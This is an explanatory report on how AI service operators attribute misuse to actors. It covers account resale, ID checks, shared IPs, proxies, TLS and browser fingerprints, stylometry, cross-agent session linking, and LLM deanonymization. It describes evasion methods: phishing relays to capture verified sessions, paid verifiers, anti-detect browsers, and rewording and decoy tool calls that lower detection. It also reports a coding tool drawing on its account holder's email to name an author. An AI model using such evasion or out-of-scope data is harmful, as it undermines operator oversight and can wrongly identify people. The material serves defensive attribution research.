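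The sign-up details of a resold account describe the seller rather than the buyer who uses it. Suppose a farm creates 300 accounts with the same card and a predictable pattern of email names, then sells them to 40 customers. The shared card and email pattern correctly link all 300 accounts to the farm, but an operator that treats them as one attacker has merged 40 actors, some of whom may only have wanted a cheap chatbot. The same caution applies to the pools of fraudulent accounts used for illicit distillation. Anthropic found that these accounts used disposable emails and virtual cards.

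An account's history may show when it changed hands. DomainTools suggests looking for long dormancy followed by a burst of activity, and for a login from a new region on a new device that is quickly followed by a new recovery address. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a paper on fake social media accounts, similarly suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but it does not test the idea. Looking for such changes would also flag people who return from parental leave or change jobs. Whether the old activity continues can help to tell a sale from a theft, because it normally stops after a sale, while the owner of a stolen key often carries on, unaware of the thief.

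Banning such accounts rarely delays the actor for long. In May 2026, Anthropic removed the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to its models. The platform's developer regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

### What identity checks add

Identity documents are the hardest of these identifiers to replace, and some operators now ask for them. OpenAI requires a government-issued ID, company documents, or both for certain models and features, and may also request a selfie (*API Organization Verification*). One person can verify only one account or organisation. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported an earlier limit of one new organisation per ID every 90 days. People who fail the check can keep using whatever they already had, so many accounts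 are not linked to an identity document.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also describes a selective check. Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations add a legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic can also require verification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

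An identity check gives the operator a name that a court or the police could follow up. It also helps link accounts. If a banned user tries to verify a second account with the same passport, the attempt connects the two. Strangers hardly ever share a passport, so the risk of mistaking two people for one is small. But a check on an organisation's account identifies only the person who completed it, who may be one of 500 employees with access.

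The person who passes an identity check may not be the person who uses the account. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to verify accounts for others. Qian relies partly on informal conversations, so the report is weak evidence of how common the practice is. It has a precedent in Worldcoin, a digital identity project based on eye scans, where middlemen sold scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. When a recruited person verifies an account, the document is genuine and the face matches it. An investigator who follows the name will find someone who was paid a little money and may never have sent a request.

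GTG-50020 tricked people into completing identity checks for it. The actor sent victims to a lookalike site that passed everything they entered on to the real service. When they completed the genuine check, the actor captured their documents and the verified session, then used that session from its own machines. A sound check can therefore identify the wrong person, because it establishes only who was present when the account was verified, and the malicious requests come later. Anthropic does not name the services involved, and the same actor's bulk sign-ups targeted exchanges and marketplaces, so the case isn't evidence that anyone has beaten an AI company's check this way.

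Some newer methods tie access more closely to a device. Passkeys replace the password with a secret held on the user's device or in a password manager, and Kirk writes that Okta has not yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Device-bound sessions, which Chrome began to support on Windows in March 2026, make a copied session token useless on another machine, but only on websites that have adopted them. API keys need a different control, such as a list of IP addresses from which the key will work. If the clinic had restricted its key to its own network, a request about ferries could have come only from there, and the operator would know to look for an intruder on that network or a member of staff.

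## What do network addresses and device fingerprints show?

Restricting a key to one network would work for the veterinary clinic because few people other than its staff use that network. Most IP addresses are harder to tie to one customer. Networks use an IP address to deliver data to the right connection, such as a home router or a rented server. A provider assigns the address to that connection for anything from minutes to years. A sender can't simply invent an address, because the model's response has to travel back to it. The operator can therefore trust that a request came through the address in its log, but the sender may have been somewhere else, and other people may have been using the same address.

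### One address, many people

A home router puts every phone and laptop in the house behind one address. Many internet providers put whole neighbourhoods behind one address, a practice known as carrier-grade NAT. They do this because IPv4, the older addressing system, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries ran out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, estimate that hundreds or even thousands of people can share an address through carrier-grade NAT. Subscribers don't choose to share an address and usually don't know they do. Offices and VPNs also put many people behind a few addresses.

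Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, using the logs of a large content delivery network, which serves websites from machines around the world. The combined traffic of many households rises and falls more smoothly each day than one household's traffic, so they looked for addresses with a smooth daily cycle. They counted the requests from each address in every hour of three weekdays and broke the counts down into regular waves. They classed an address as "massively shared" if its strongest wave repeated every 24 hours and its three strongest waves together closely matched the real traffic. When they combined the traffic of addresses known to serve one household each, they needed between 45 and 160 addresses to pass this test, depending on the network. An address that passes therefore probably has at least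 50 to 100 subscribers behind it.

Only 1.6 percent of active IPv4 addresses passed the test, but they sent 41.1 percent of IPv4 requests. In Somalia, 97 percent of traffic came from such addresses, compared with 29 percent in Europe. Their worldwide share of traffic rose from 36 percent in January 2024 to 45 percent in October 2025. The test can give false positives. An AI search tool on a cloud server produced the same smooth daily wave because it fetched pages whenever its users asked a question.

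Two accounts that log in from the same carrier-shared address have little in common beyond an internet provider and perhaps a region. Blocking the address would also block many other users. According to Giotsas and Fayed, Cloudflare's customers limit traffic from carrier-shared addresses three times as often as from others, although the typical share of bot traffic is almost the same (4.8 and 4.7 percent). The provider may still be able to identify which subscriber sent a request, but it usually needs the exact time and the source port, a number that distinguishes connections behind the same address. The log record in the ferry case had an address but no port.

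Sharing is rarer under the newer system, IPv6, because addresses are plentiful. A household typically receives a whole block of them, and its devices may switch between addresses within the block, so an operator should compare blocks instead of full addresses. However, Hsu and colleagues found a large US mobile provider that appears to share blocks among subscribers.

### One person, many addresses

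A residential proxy service routes a customer's traffic through software on devices in other people's homes, so one customer can appear at thousands of home IP addresses. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), some devices come with the software installed, while other people install an app that contains it, sometimes in return for payment for their "unused bandwidth". Google estimated that one network, NetNut, had at least 2 million devices, and found that they included smart TVs and streaming boxes. In one week of June 2026, 316 separate threat groups, including both criminals and spies, used addresses that Google suspected of belonging to NetNut.

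These addresses change quickly. The address-data company IPinfo subscribes to proxy services and connects through them to see which addresses come up. Martins and Donnini's *The Residential Proxy Problem* reports that IPinfo found over 170 million addresses this way in 90 days, and that 60 percent of them appeared only once. Some of those may have stayed in use without IPinfo drawing them again. IPinfo sells proxy detection, so it has an interest in making the problem look hard, but GreyNoise found a similar pattern using a different method. GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* reports that 78 percent of the residential addresses appeared only once or twice in 4 billion sessions of traffic that reached the company's sensors between November 2025 and February 2026.

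So an operator that groups accounts by address will count one proxy customer as many actors. It may also merge unrelated attackers, because two of them can use the same home connection in the same week. Knowing which proxy service an address belongs to doesn't help much either, because Martins and Donnini found 46 percent of the addresses in more than one provider's network. When Google disrupted another network, IPIDEA, in January 2026, it saw proxy companies replace lost devices by buying capacity from competitors. Google counted more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA in a single week (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*).

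A household whose connection is used as a proxy also keeps using it, so the same address may carry an attack at three o'clock and a film for its owner at six. A list of recent proxy addresses is useful as a warning that the apparent location means little, but an old list mostly contains the addresses of ordinary homes.

An address is much better evidence when the actor controls the machine behind it. According to Anthropic, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used ten rented Amazon servers to search apps for passwords and keys, and exposed the address of a staging server. The cloud company can look up which customer had that address at the time, though the customer's account may be stolen or paid for with someone else's card. One early login from an actor's own connection can likewise be more useful to an investigator than thousands of later logins through proxies.

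### Network labels, locations and working hours

Commercial databases label the network each address belongs to, usually as an internet provider, hosting company, business, school or government body. A hosting label suggests a server instead of a person at home. That would be a reason to look more closely at someone using a chat website, but it is normal for API traffic, since most business software runs on servers. A person can also be behind a hosting address. Hsu and colleagues found that cloud networks sent 12 to 14 percent of massively shared IPv4 traffic, mostly from addresses with several kinds of client software, which suggests people browsing through VPNs and office gateways.

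The labels can also be wrong. GreyNoise checked a set of addresses labelled residential against another company's scans and found that 42 percent were ordinary home connections, another 20 percent were hacked home equipment, and the remaining 38 percent were mislabelled servers or scanners. These addresses came from hostile traffic, where servers are common, so the error rate among ordinary customers is probably lower.

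Location data is more accurate at the country level, and the supplier of the database that Hsu and colleagues used guarantees 99 percent accuracy. A 1 percent error rate can still produce many false matches in a search for something rare. Suppose an operator has a million users, and 200 of them are in a small country that the operator doesn't serve. The database places 10,000 users in the wrong country, and if only 2 percent of those are placed in the small country, about half of the users who appear to be there are somewhere else. Even a correct entry gives only the location of the connection's last stop, which for a VPN user is the VPN's server.

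Request times give a separate clue to location. In the ferry case, 260 requests on the clinic's key arrived between 1 and 5 a.m. If those times are in UTC, they fall between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. in Tokyo and between 6 and 10 p.m. in Los Angeles. They would fit an office worker in Tokyo, a hobbyist in Los Angeles, or a scheduled job anywhere. Several weeks of activity would narrow this down, especially if they showed regular days off or a one-hour shift for daylight saving time, which only some countries observe.

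Proxies and automation both weaken evidence based on the timing of activity. GreyNoise found that hostile traffic from addresses in India fell by 34 percent between the daytime peak and the overnight low, while traffic from servers varied by less than 3 percent. GreyNoise attributes the drop to infected home computers that their owners switch off at night. An analyst who took this pattern for the attackers' working hours would have placed them in India because of when their victims' computers were on. An AI agent that works unattended can run at any hour, although the person in charge of it may still give instructions at regular hours.

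### What an encrypted connection reveals

A proxy changes the address on a request but often leaves traces of the sender's software intact. One of these comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web and API traffic. The client and server must first agree on how to encrypt, so the client opens with a readable message called the ClientHello. It lists the TLS versions the client supports, the ciphers (encryption methods) it will accept, and its extensions (optional features). The software determines these choices, not the user, so Chrome and a Python script send different lists.

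In 2017, Salesforce researchers introduced JA3, a method for turning the message into a short code. It joins the version, ciphers, extensions and some other encryption settings into one line of text, in the order the client sent them, and hashes the line. Two clients therefore get the same code only if their lists match in content and order.

In January 2023, Chrome began sending its TLS extensions in a random order on each connection. Foote, Kumar and Woodson calculate in *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation* that there are close to 15 factorial possible orders, or about a trillion. Practically every connection from Chrome therefore gets a new JA3 code, and one browser looks like thousands. Google made the change because Chrome's encryption would have been harder to change later if servers had come to depend on a fixed order.

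The security company FoxIO released a replacement, JA4, in September 2023. JA4 sorts the ciphers and extensions before hashing them, so shuffling them no longer changes the code. It also leaves part of the code readable. Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* gives the example t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_b186095e22b6, which breaks down as follows.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | TLS over TCP, the usual kind of connection |
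| 13 | TLS version 1.3 |
| d | The client named the domain it wanted |
| 15 | Number of ciphers offered |
| 16 | Number of extensions |
| h2 | The client's first choice of web protocol, HTTP/2 |
| 8daaf6152771 | Hash of the sorted ciphers |
| b186095e22b6 | Hash of the sorted extensions and related settings |

A JA4 fingerprint has three parts that can be matched separately. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes an actor who scanned the internet offering only one cipher at a time and constantly changing it. Each change produced a new JA3 fingerprint but altered only the middle part of the JA4 fingerprint, so GreyNoise could track the actor by the other two parts.

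Most actors are harder to single out, because a JA4 code identifies a kind of software, not an individual copy. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, report that Cloudflare sees over 15 million different JA4 codes a day, from more than 500 million different user agents (the descriptions that programs send of themselves). Different programs built on the same encryption library can also share a code, and an update can change a program's code overnight. JA3 codes changed in the same way, and some of Cloudflare's customers blocked a new one, then found that it belonged to a new browser release. The code may not describe the user's own software at all, because some office security gateways open a new encrypted connection on behalf of their staff. The server then receives the gateway's handshake for everyone in the building.

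### Browser fingerprints, measured in bits

A website can collect far more information from a browser. A script on the page can read the screen size, time zone, languages, graphics chip and many other settings, and combine them into a fingerprint. How well the fingerprint distinguishes one browser from others depends on how rare the combination is, even if each setting is common. Rarity is usually measured in bits.

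A trait shared by one visitor in N carries log2(N) bits of identifying information. A trait shared by half of all visitors carries 1 bit, and one shared by one in eight carries 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each additional bit halves the number of candidates, so picking out one visitor in a million takes about 20 bits. When traits are independent, their bits can be added together.

In 2010, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation used this measure in *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*, the first large study of browser fingerprinting. He collected fingerprints from 470,161 browsers through a public test site. At least 83.6 percent of the browsers had a fingerprint that was unique in the collection, and the figure was 94.2 percent for browsers with the Flash or Java add-ons. Most visitors had heard of the site through technology news and social media, so their browsers may have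 been more unusual than other people's.

Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024), in *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?*, tested a broader group of 8,400 people in the United States who were paid to take a survey and agreed to share their browser data. The graphics chip carried 6.8 bits of identifying information on average, screen size 5.5, the browser's description of itself 4.6 and the time zone 2.1. Specific values can carry much more or less than the average. Many Apple devices report the same graphics chip, "Apple GPU", while a value that only one of the 8,400 participants had would carry 13 bits.

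The averages for all 13 traits in the study add up to more than 33 bits, which would be enough to pick out one person among 8 billion. The combined fingerprint provided only 12.1 bits, partly because the traits overlap. An analyst who knows that a device is an iPhone learns little from also knowing that it has a touch screen and an Apple graphics chip. The sample size also limited the result, since a fingerprint can provide at most log2(8,400), or about 13 bits, among 8,400 people.

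About 60 percent of the participants had a unique fingerprint, but a fingerprint that is unique in a small sample may not be unique among millions of users. An earlier study on a French news site, which Berke and colleagues summarise, collected over 2 million fingerprints and found that only 33.6 percent were unique. An operator should therefore measure how rare a fingerprint is in its own traffic before using it to link two accounts.

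Fingerprints also go out of date. Berke and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which half of the browsers' fingerprints changed in less than five days, and 80 percent in less than ten. Many such changes are small, such as a new version number after an update, and the researchers who ran that study developed ways to follow a browser through them. A match on a rare fingerprint is therefore better evidence than a mismatch. Two accounts with different fingerprints a week apart may still belong to one person, using either one laptop or two.

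### Why API clients are harder to tell apart

Most of this evidence is missing from API traffic. A program that calls a model has no screen to measure, and the operator can't send it a script to identify its graphics chip. The operator sees an address, a TLS handshake and some headers that give details such as the client library's name and version. Thousands of legitimate developers use the same library, often the provider's own, and run it on the same few cloud platforms. Many also start from the same ready-made system image, so their servers are identical in every respect the operator can observe.

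The invented figures below compare one visitor to a chat website with one API client. Each fraction is calculated only among those who already match on the rows above it, so the bits can be added without double-counting overlap. For example, the time zone adds just 1 bit because the network's region already makes it easy to guess.

| Trait | Web visitor | API client |
|---|---|---|
| Software, version and operating system | 1 in 16 (4 bits) | 1 in 8 (3 bits) |
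| Network and region | 1 in 16 (4 bits) | 1 in 16 (4 bits) |
| Time zone setting | 1 in 2 (1 bit) | Not available |
| Languages | 1 in 4 (2 bits) | Not available |
| Screen size | 1 in 16 (4 bits) | Not available |
| Graphics chip | 1 in 16 (4 bits) | Not available |
| Total | 19 bits | 7 bits |

One visitor in 524,288 would match the web visitor's 19 bits, so the operator would expect about two matches in a million visitors. The API client's 7 bits would match one client in 128, or about 7,800 in a million. If both were using proxies, the operator would have to disregard the network row, which would leave about 30 candidates on the website and 125,000 on the API.

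An actor with unusual software is easier to find. A handshake that only one API client in 50,000 sends provides 15.6 bits of identifying information and would narrow a million clients to about 20. That rarity may not last, because a new library can become common within a month.

Seven bits may also be enough when the operator has only a few candidates, such as the owner of a stolen key and the thief. If the clinic's server has always used one Python library, requests on the same key from a JavaScript library stand out. They might still be legitimate, since the practice manager could be using the key from a laptop with different software. The operator also couldn't spot a thief this way if the thief happened to use the same library as the clinic.

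### Browsers that alter their fingerprints

"Anti-detect" browsers let one person appear to use a different device for each account, and Kirk reports that thieves use them together with proxies when they replay stolen session tokens. These browsers cause operators that rely on fingerprints to mistake one person for several. They also make a matching fingerprint weaker evidence that two sessions came from the same person, because a thief may be able to imitate the victim's kind of device.

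Inconsistent technical details can reveal a disguised client. A browser may be identified as Chrome on Windows while its handshake comes from a Python library, or as a phone browser while it reports a desktop graphics chip. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that exposed large numbers of bots by comparing their claimed browser with their handshake. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent 12 automated tools, including six AI web-browsing agents, to test sites that recorded their network traffic, headers and browser fingerprints. They found that features meant to hide the tools often made them easier to detect.

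That result concerns telling bots from people, which is easier than telling one person from another. It also doesn't cover consistent disguises. *Applying JEPA-Style Predictive Learning to JA4-Derived Network Fingerprints* (2026) cites 2019 research in which clients convincingly imitated the handshakes of other software. An operator can't infer how many good disguises it has missed from the number of clumsy ones it catches.

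Inconsistencies have innocent causes too. Brave, a popular privacy browser, returns random values when a website asks for its list of plug-ins, and an office gateway can replace an ordinary browser's handshake with its own. So a mismatch shows at most that something altered the traffic. But if the same unusual mismatch recurs across accounts, it can help link them. Suppose several accounts in the ferry case showed the same impossible pairing of phone model and graphics chip, found in only one visitor in 100,000. That pairing would carry 16.6 bits of identifying information, nearly as much as the web visitor's whole fingerprint in the table. However, it might come from a fault in one version of an anti-detect browser, and then every customer with that version would share it.

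## Can an attacker be recognised by writing style and tool use?

An actor who changes account, address and browser usually keeps writing and working in the same way. Someone who types "teh" for "the" will probably do it in the next account too, and an attacker who prefers to look for password files first will probably do so on every target. These habits are harder to change than a phone number, but they are also harder to measure, and unrelated people can share them.

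### Measuring writing style

Stylometry infers who wrote a text from measurable writing habits. One of its simplest units is the character n-gram, a sequence of n characters, including spaces. The prompt "pls fix teh login" contains 15 three-character sequences, and "pls run teh script" contains 16. They share five, all from "pls", "teh" and the spaces around them.

Cosine similarity turns this overlap into a score, from 0 for texts with no n-grams in common to 1 for texts with the same n-grams in the same proportions. If no n-gram repeats within either prompt, the score is the number of shared n-grams divided by the square root of the product of the two prompts' n-gram counts. Here that is 5 / √(15 × 16), or 0.32.

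Now suppose a different person, who types carefully, writes "please run the script". This prompt shares nine n-grams with "pls run teh script" and scores 0.52 against it, because both make the same request. A raw n-gram comparison can therefore score two people with the same task as more alike than one person with two tasks.

One remedy is to give rare n-grams more weight, so that "teh" counts for more than "run". Another is to mask the words that reveal the topic. Zeng and Nini (2026) did this in some of the tests in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels. That left punctuation and small words such as prepositions, which a person uses in much the same way whatever the topic.

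Researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve) to report how well a score separates same-author pairs of texts from different-author pairs. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three same-author pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two different-author pairs score 0.5 and 0.3. The same-author pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

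Writing style alone can distinguish authors very well when there is enough text. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared six neural networks trained to represent writing style, using Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The best network reached an AUC of 0.96, even though no one had reviewed the same kind of product twice. A one-line request to fix a login page contains far less text from which to measure style.

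Stylometry is harder to test on real prompts because researchers rarely know who wrote them. Several recent studies use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that identifies users by hashed IP address. *PromptPrint* (2026) covers 1,034 of these users, each with at least 20 prompts, and keeps only the first message of each conversation because people start to copy the model's vocabulary later on. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which also uses WildChat, warns that hashed addresses identify users far less reliably than logins and cookies do. Strangers whose carrier gives them the same address would count as one writer. An operator can run a better test on its own logs by checking how often two sessions from one account score as more similar in style than two sessions from different accounts.

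### Linking attack sessions at a gateway

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues) studies attacks spread over several agents behind one gateway, and combines writing style with tool use to connect them. The agents share no memory or messages, so only the gateway has the records needed to do this.

The method compares sessions on three blocks of features. The first, structure, covers how a session uses tools. It counts single tool calls and runs of two or three, marking whether each call succeeded, as in "read file (worked), connect to server (failed), search (worked)". It also counts what comes straight after a failure, since one attacker may retry while another switches tools. Finally, it counts how often the session uses each broad type of attack tactic.

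The timing block covers the number of tool calls, the length of the session, the gaps between calls and the amount of data in each call. The style block counts runs of three to five characters in the prompt and gives rare runs more weight. It does the same for bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it still works when a prompt switches to another script.

For each block, the method calculates the cosine similarity of the two sessions. The final score is a weighted sum:

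score = 0.6 × structure + 0 × timing + 0.4 × style

Suppose two sessions in the ferry case have similarities of 0.7 for structure, 0.9 for timing and 0.4 for style. Their score is 0.42 + 0 + 0.16, or 0.58. Their almost identical timing adds nothing because timing has a weight of 0. Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying every combination in steps of 0.1 on sessions whose campaigns they knew, and keeping the one that produced the most accurate groups. Once the weights are fixed, the method can link new sessions without information about any campaign.

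They found no public benchmark that suited this task, so they built one with 2,000 sessions. Of these, 70 percent are benign tasks adapted from two existing agent benchmarks, 15 percent are isolated attacks, and 15 percent (300 sessions) come from 24 campaigns. Each campaign has an invented attacker with an assigned writing style, preferred tools, timing and type of payload. Language models, mainly GPT-5.5, generated the sessions.

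| Basis of the comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full weighted score | 0.82 |
| Structure alone | 0.78 |
| Style alone | 0.71 |
| Timing alone | 0.56 |
| Detectors that rate one session at a time | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| Language models asked to group the sessions | 0.50 to 0.51 |

The exact weights hardly matter, since giving structure and style equal weight produced an AUC of 0.825. The single-session detectors rate how dangerous a session is, and Park and colleagues treated two sessions as similar if their ratings were similar. These detectors did badly because two unrelated attacks can be equally dangerous.

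The language models received the sessions in 40 batches of 50, so they could not match sessions in different batches. Park and colleagues accept that a language model may beat their score when all the sessions fit into one batch. The near-chance results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would compare 30 suspicious sessions that an analyst had already picked out.

### Where the score drops

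The AUC of 0.82 comes from comparing campaign sessions with one another, without the benign traffic that makes up most of a real log. The benchmark's 2,000 sessions form 1,999,000 possible pairs, and only 1,728, fewer than one in a thousand, belong to the same campaign. When Park and colleagues ranked all the pairs, two of the top 20 were correct, which is over 100 times better than chance but would still leave an analyst checking 18 false matches. The top 100 contained only five of the 1,728 true pairs.

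Sorting the sessions into groups automatically also worked poorly. On a scale where 1 means perfect groups, it scored 0.27 for all sessions and 0.44 for campaign sessions alone. Benign work has recurring patterns too, so a team with steady habits can look like a campaign.

Some of the score reflects the attackers' goals rather than their identities. The benchmark has four payload families, and among sessions with the same family the AUC fell to 0.599. Operators often face this harder problem, for example when they want to know whether two attempts to steal passwords came from the same attacker.

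Shared writing styles were an even bigger problem. Park and colleagues generated 120 new sessions in which every attacker wrote in two styles and several attackers used each style. They then tested whether one attacker's sessions in different styles would score as more similar than different attackers' sessions in the same style. The full score again had an AUC of 0.599. Structure alone held at 0.686, but style alone fell to 0.271, which is worse than guessing, because it usually rated two attackers with the same style as more alike than one attacker with two styles. When another model generated the sessions, the AUC for structure was the same and the AUC for style fell to 0.197.

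Tests on real agent software suggest that operators should not rely on tool use alone. With the same weights, the AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71 in controlled runs on OpenClaw and LangGraph, two frameworks for building agents. In the smaller LangGraph test, style alone reached 0.774 and structure alone only 0.564. This may be because the framework and the model largely determine which tools an agent calls, whoever is attacking it. An operator would have to measure which block of features works best on its own traffic.

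Park and colleagues also altered their sessions to imitate attackers who try to hide. Simple changes to wording, timing and tool order lowered the AUC only to 0.807. In a separate set of 800 sessions, an attacker who knew about the three blocks but could not see the scores lowered it from 0.852 to 0.833. An earlier internal run with heavier rewording and decoy tool calls lowered the AUC to 0.680, but they preferred to publish the smaller drop, which others can reproduce. They did not test an attacker who can see the detector's scores and keep adjusting until the scores fall, so we don't know how well the method resists a determined opponent.

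The score also depends on what the gateway keeps. Removing the prompts reduced the AUC from 0.818 to 0.784 on the benchmark, and from 0.664 to 0.564 on LangGraph. Losing a random half of the tool events reduced the benchmark AUC to 0.757. An operator that has to delete prompts can keep n-gram counts from them, which, unlike hashes, can match near-copies. But these counts can also capture an innocent employee's writing habits, so they need protection too.

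Park and colleagues recommend using the score to choose which sessions an analyst should read together. They warn against blocking anyone based on it, and their results support this warning.

### Matching prompts to people with language models

N-grams capture writing style but very little of what people reveal about themselves. Language models can use both. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that matches anonymous accounts to people in four steps. A model first summarises the personal details in an account's posts. A search then finds the candidates with the most similar summaries. Next, a model reasons about this shortlist and picks one candidate or none. Finally, the system uses a confidence score to allow doubtful matches to be discarded.

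In one test, researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts. The search step alone found 4.4 percent, and an older method that compared fixed attributes such as city and employer found 0.1 percent. With the threshold set so that 90 percent of answers were right, the share found fell only from 68 percent among 1,000 candidates to 55 percent among 89,000.

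Another test is closer to the problem of a banned user who comes back. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, separated by a year, as if each user had abandoned one account and opened another. They searched 10,000 candidates for the later comments of 5,000 users. They matched about a third of these users, and 99 percent of the matches were correct.

Every account in both tests had a match, but most accounts on an AI service have no banned predecessor, which makes false matches a much bigger problem there. Suppose a system finds the right account for half of the users who have a match, picks the wrong account for 2 percent of them, and picks an account for 0.5 percent of users who have no match. If every user has a match, 96 percent of its answers are right, but this falls to 49 percent if only one user in 100 has a match. Lermen and colleagues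 estimate that with a stricter threshold, 90 percent of answers could still be right when only one user in 10,000 has a match, but the system would then find only about 9 percent of the matches.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because people who link their accounts publicly are not trying hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues also say that their system relies mainly on content, which stylometry is meant to exclude. How well the system would work on prompts therefore depends on what people disclose in them.

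*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a small test on 1,916 real, anonymised ChatGPT sessions from the researchers' own group, with at most 12 possible users. A model selected 30 conversations with private details and left out those mostly about debugging or grammar. An AI agent combined hints about location, employer, research topic and publications with the timing of events in the logs, and correctly named one member of the group. An attacker's sessions may consist largely of the kind of programming work left out here, so the method is more promising for people who describe their jobs in their conversations, as the Iranian propaganda workers did.

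The newest work is *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates or web search. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. It also found the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. When it stated a confidence of at least 25 percent, it was right 87 percent of the time.

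The models mostly recognise people whose writing was probably in their training data. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified 69 percent of comments by users with over 500 posts in the same forum in the past year, but only 2 percent of comments by users with none. An attacker who is a prolific blogger might be recognisable from one long prompt, but one who has published nothing would probably not be. A shortlist of candidates also makes identification easier. When Desai and colleagues gave the model the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its success rate on a sample of the reviews rose from 55 to 76 percent.

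In an early run, a coding tool had access to its account holder's email address and quoted it when naming the author of a text. The account holder had written the text. An operator that asks a model to name a writer should keep account details out of the model's reach. Otherwise the model may name the person the operator already suspects, and the operator may mistake that answer for independent evidence.

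A model's judgement is also easier to check when it is based on measurements. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes a system in which software measures features of writing style and a language model then weighs the results.

### AI-written prompts, templates and translation

Style evidence is weaker when the actor didn't write the prompt. An attacker can ask one model to draft the prompts for another, or hand the attack to an agent that writes its own prompts. The prompts then have the model's style, which thousands of other users' prompts may share. Desai and colleagues found that models could correctly attribute only 1 to 4 percent of the recent peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written, while Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 28 percent of the recent reviews without that label.

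Having a model reword a text only partly hides who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of several colleagues' private peer reviews while keeping the content. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each identified the right author for about 41 percent of the original reviews, but for only about 15 percent of the reworded ones. The content alone was still enough to identify some of the reviewers.

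Copied templates have the opposite effect, since two strangers will look almost identical in an n-gram comparison if both paste in the same long instruction file. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), which tests whether prompts alone can re-identify users, removes text that users did not write, such as the system prompts and tool descriptions that coding software adds automatically. It also drops conversations from different users that begin or end with the same 50 characters. Most of these conversations came from bots. An operator could likewise set copied text aside before comparing style. The copied text may still be useful evidence of which toolkit an actor has, especially if few others have it.

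Translation replaces most of a writer's character n-grams. In one test by Park and colleagues, combining multilingual prompts with shuffled tool calls and altered timing lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.808, the largest drop among the seven versions they released. The effect was modest partly because the score also uses tool calls, which stay the same in any language.

An unusual language can also help identify an attacker. The prompt anonymity benchmark leaves out prompts in languages other than English because they are so rare in its data that the language alone would identify users. On a service with many thousands of Turkish speakers, Turkish would narrow the search much less.

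### Deliberate imitation

An actor may also copy another person's style, either to hide or to frame someone. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists noticed that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

Simple methods are easier to fool. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an experiment in which online workers read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then described their own day in a similar style. Two older attribution methods attributed these descriptions to McCarthy half the time.

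Language models make imitation easier, but researchers disagree about how well it works. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used small, freely available models to attack a program that judges whether two texts have the same author. When the models rewrote a text to hide its author, the program failed to recognise the author in up to 92 percent of cases. It started to fail only once a model had reworded about half of the text. Imitating a particular author was harder. The models succeeded 50 to 55 percent of the time on average, and up to 78 percent of the time for one target.

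Two later studies found imitation much less effective. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate people's emails, text messages and tweets, then tested the imitations with six methods of verifying authorship. The methods rejected most of the imitations, and some rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. One reason is that the model's wording was more varied than that of people, who repeat their favourite phrases.

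Gupta and Ishihara gave six newer models three reviews by each of 100 people and asked for a new review in each person's style. Five of the models passed as the person no more than 3 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5 percent of the time, but it had copied whole sentences from the samples. With the simpler of two prompts, it reproduced 743 sentences exactly, compared with 58 exact matches between people's own reviews. A check for copied sentences would have exposed many of these imitations.

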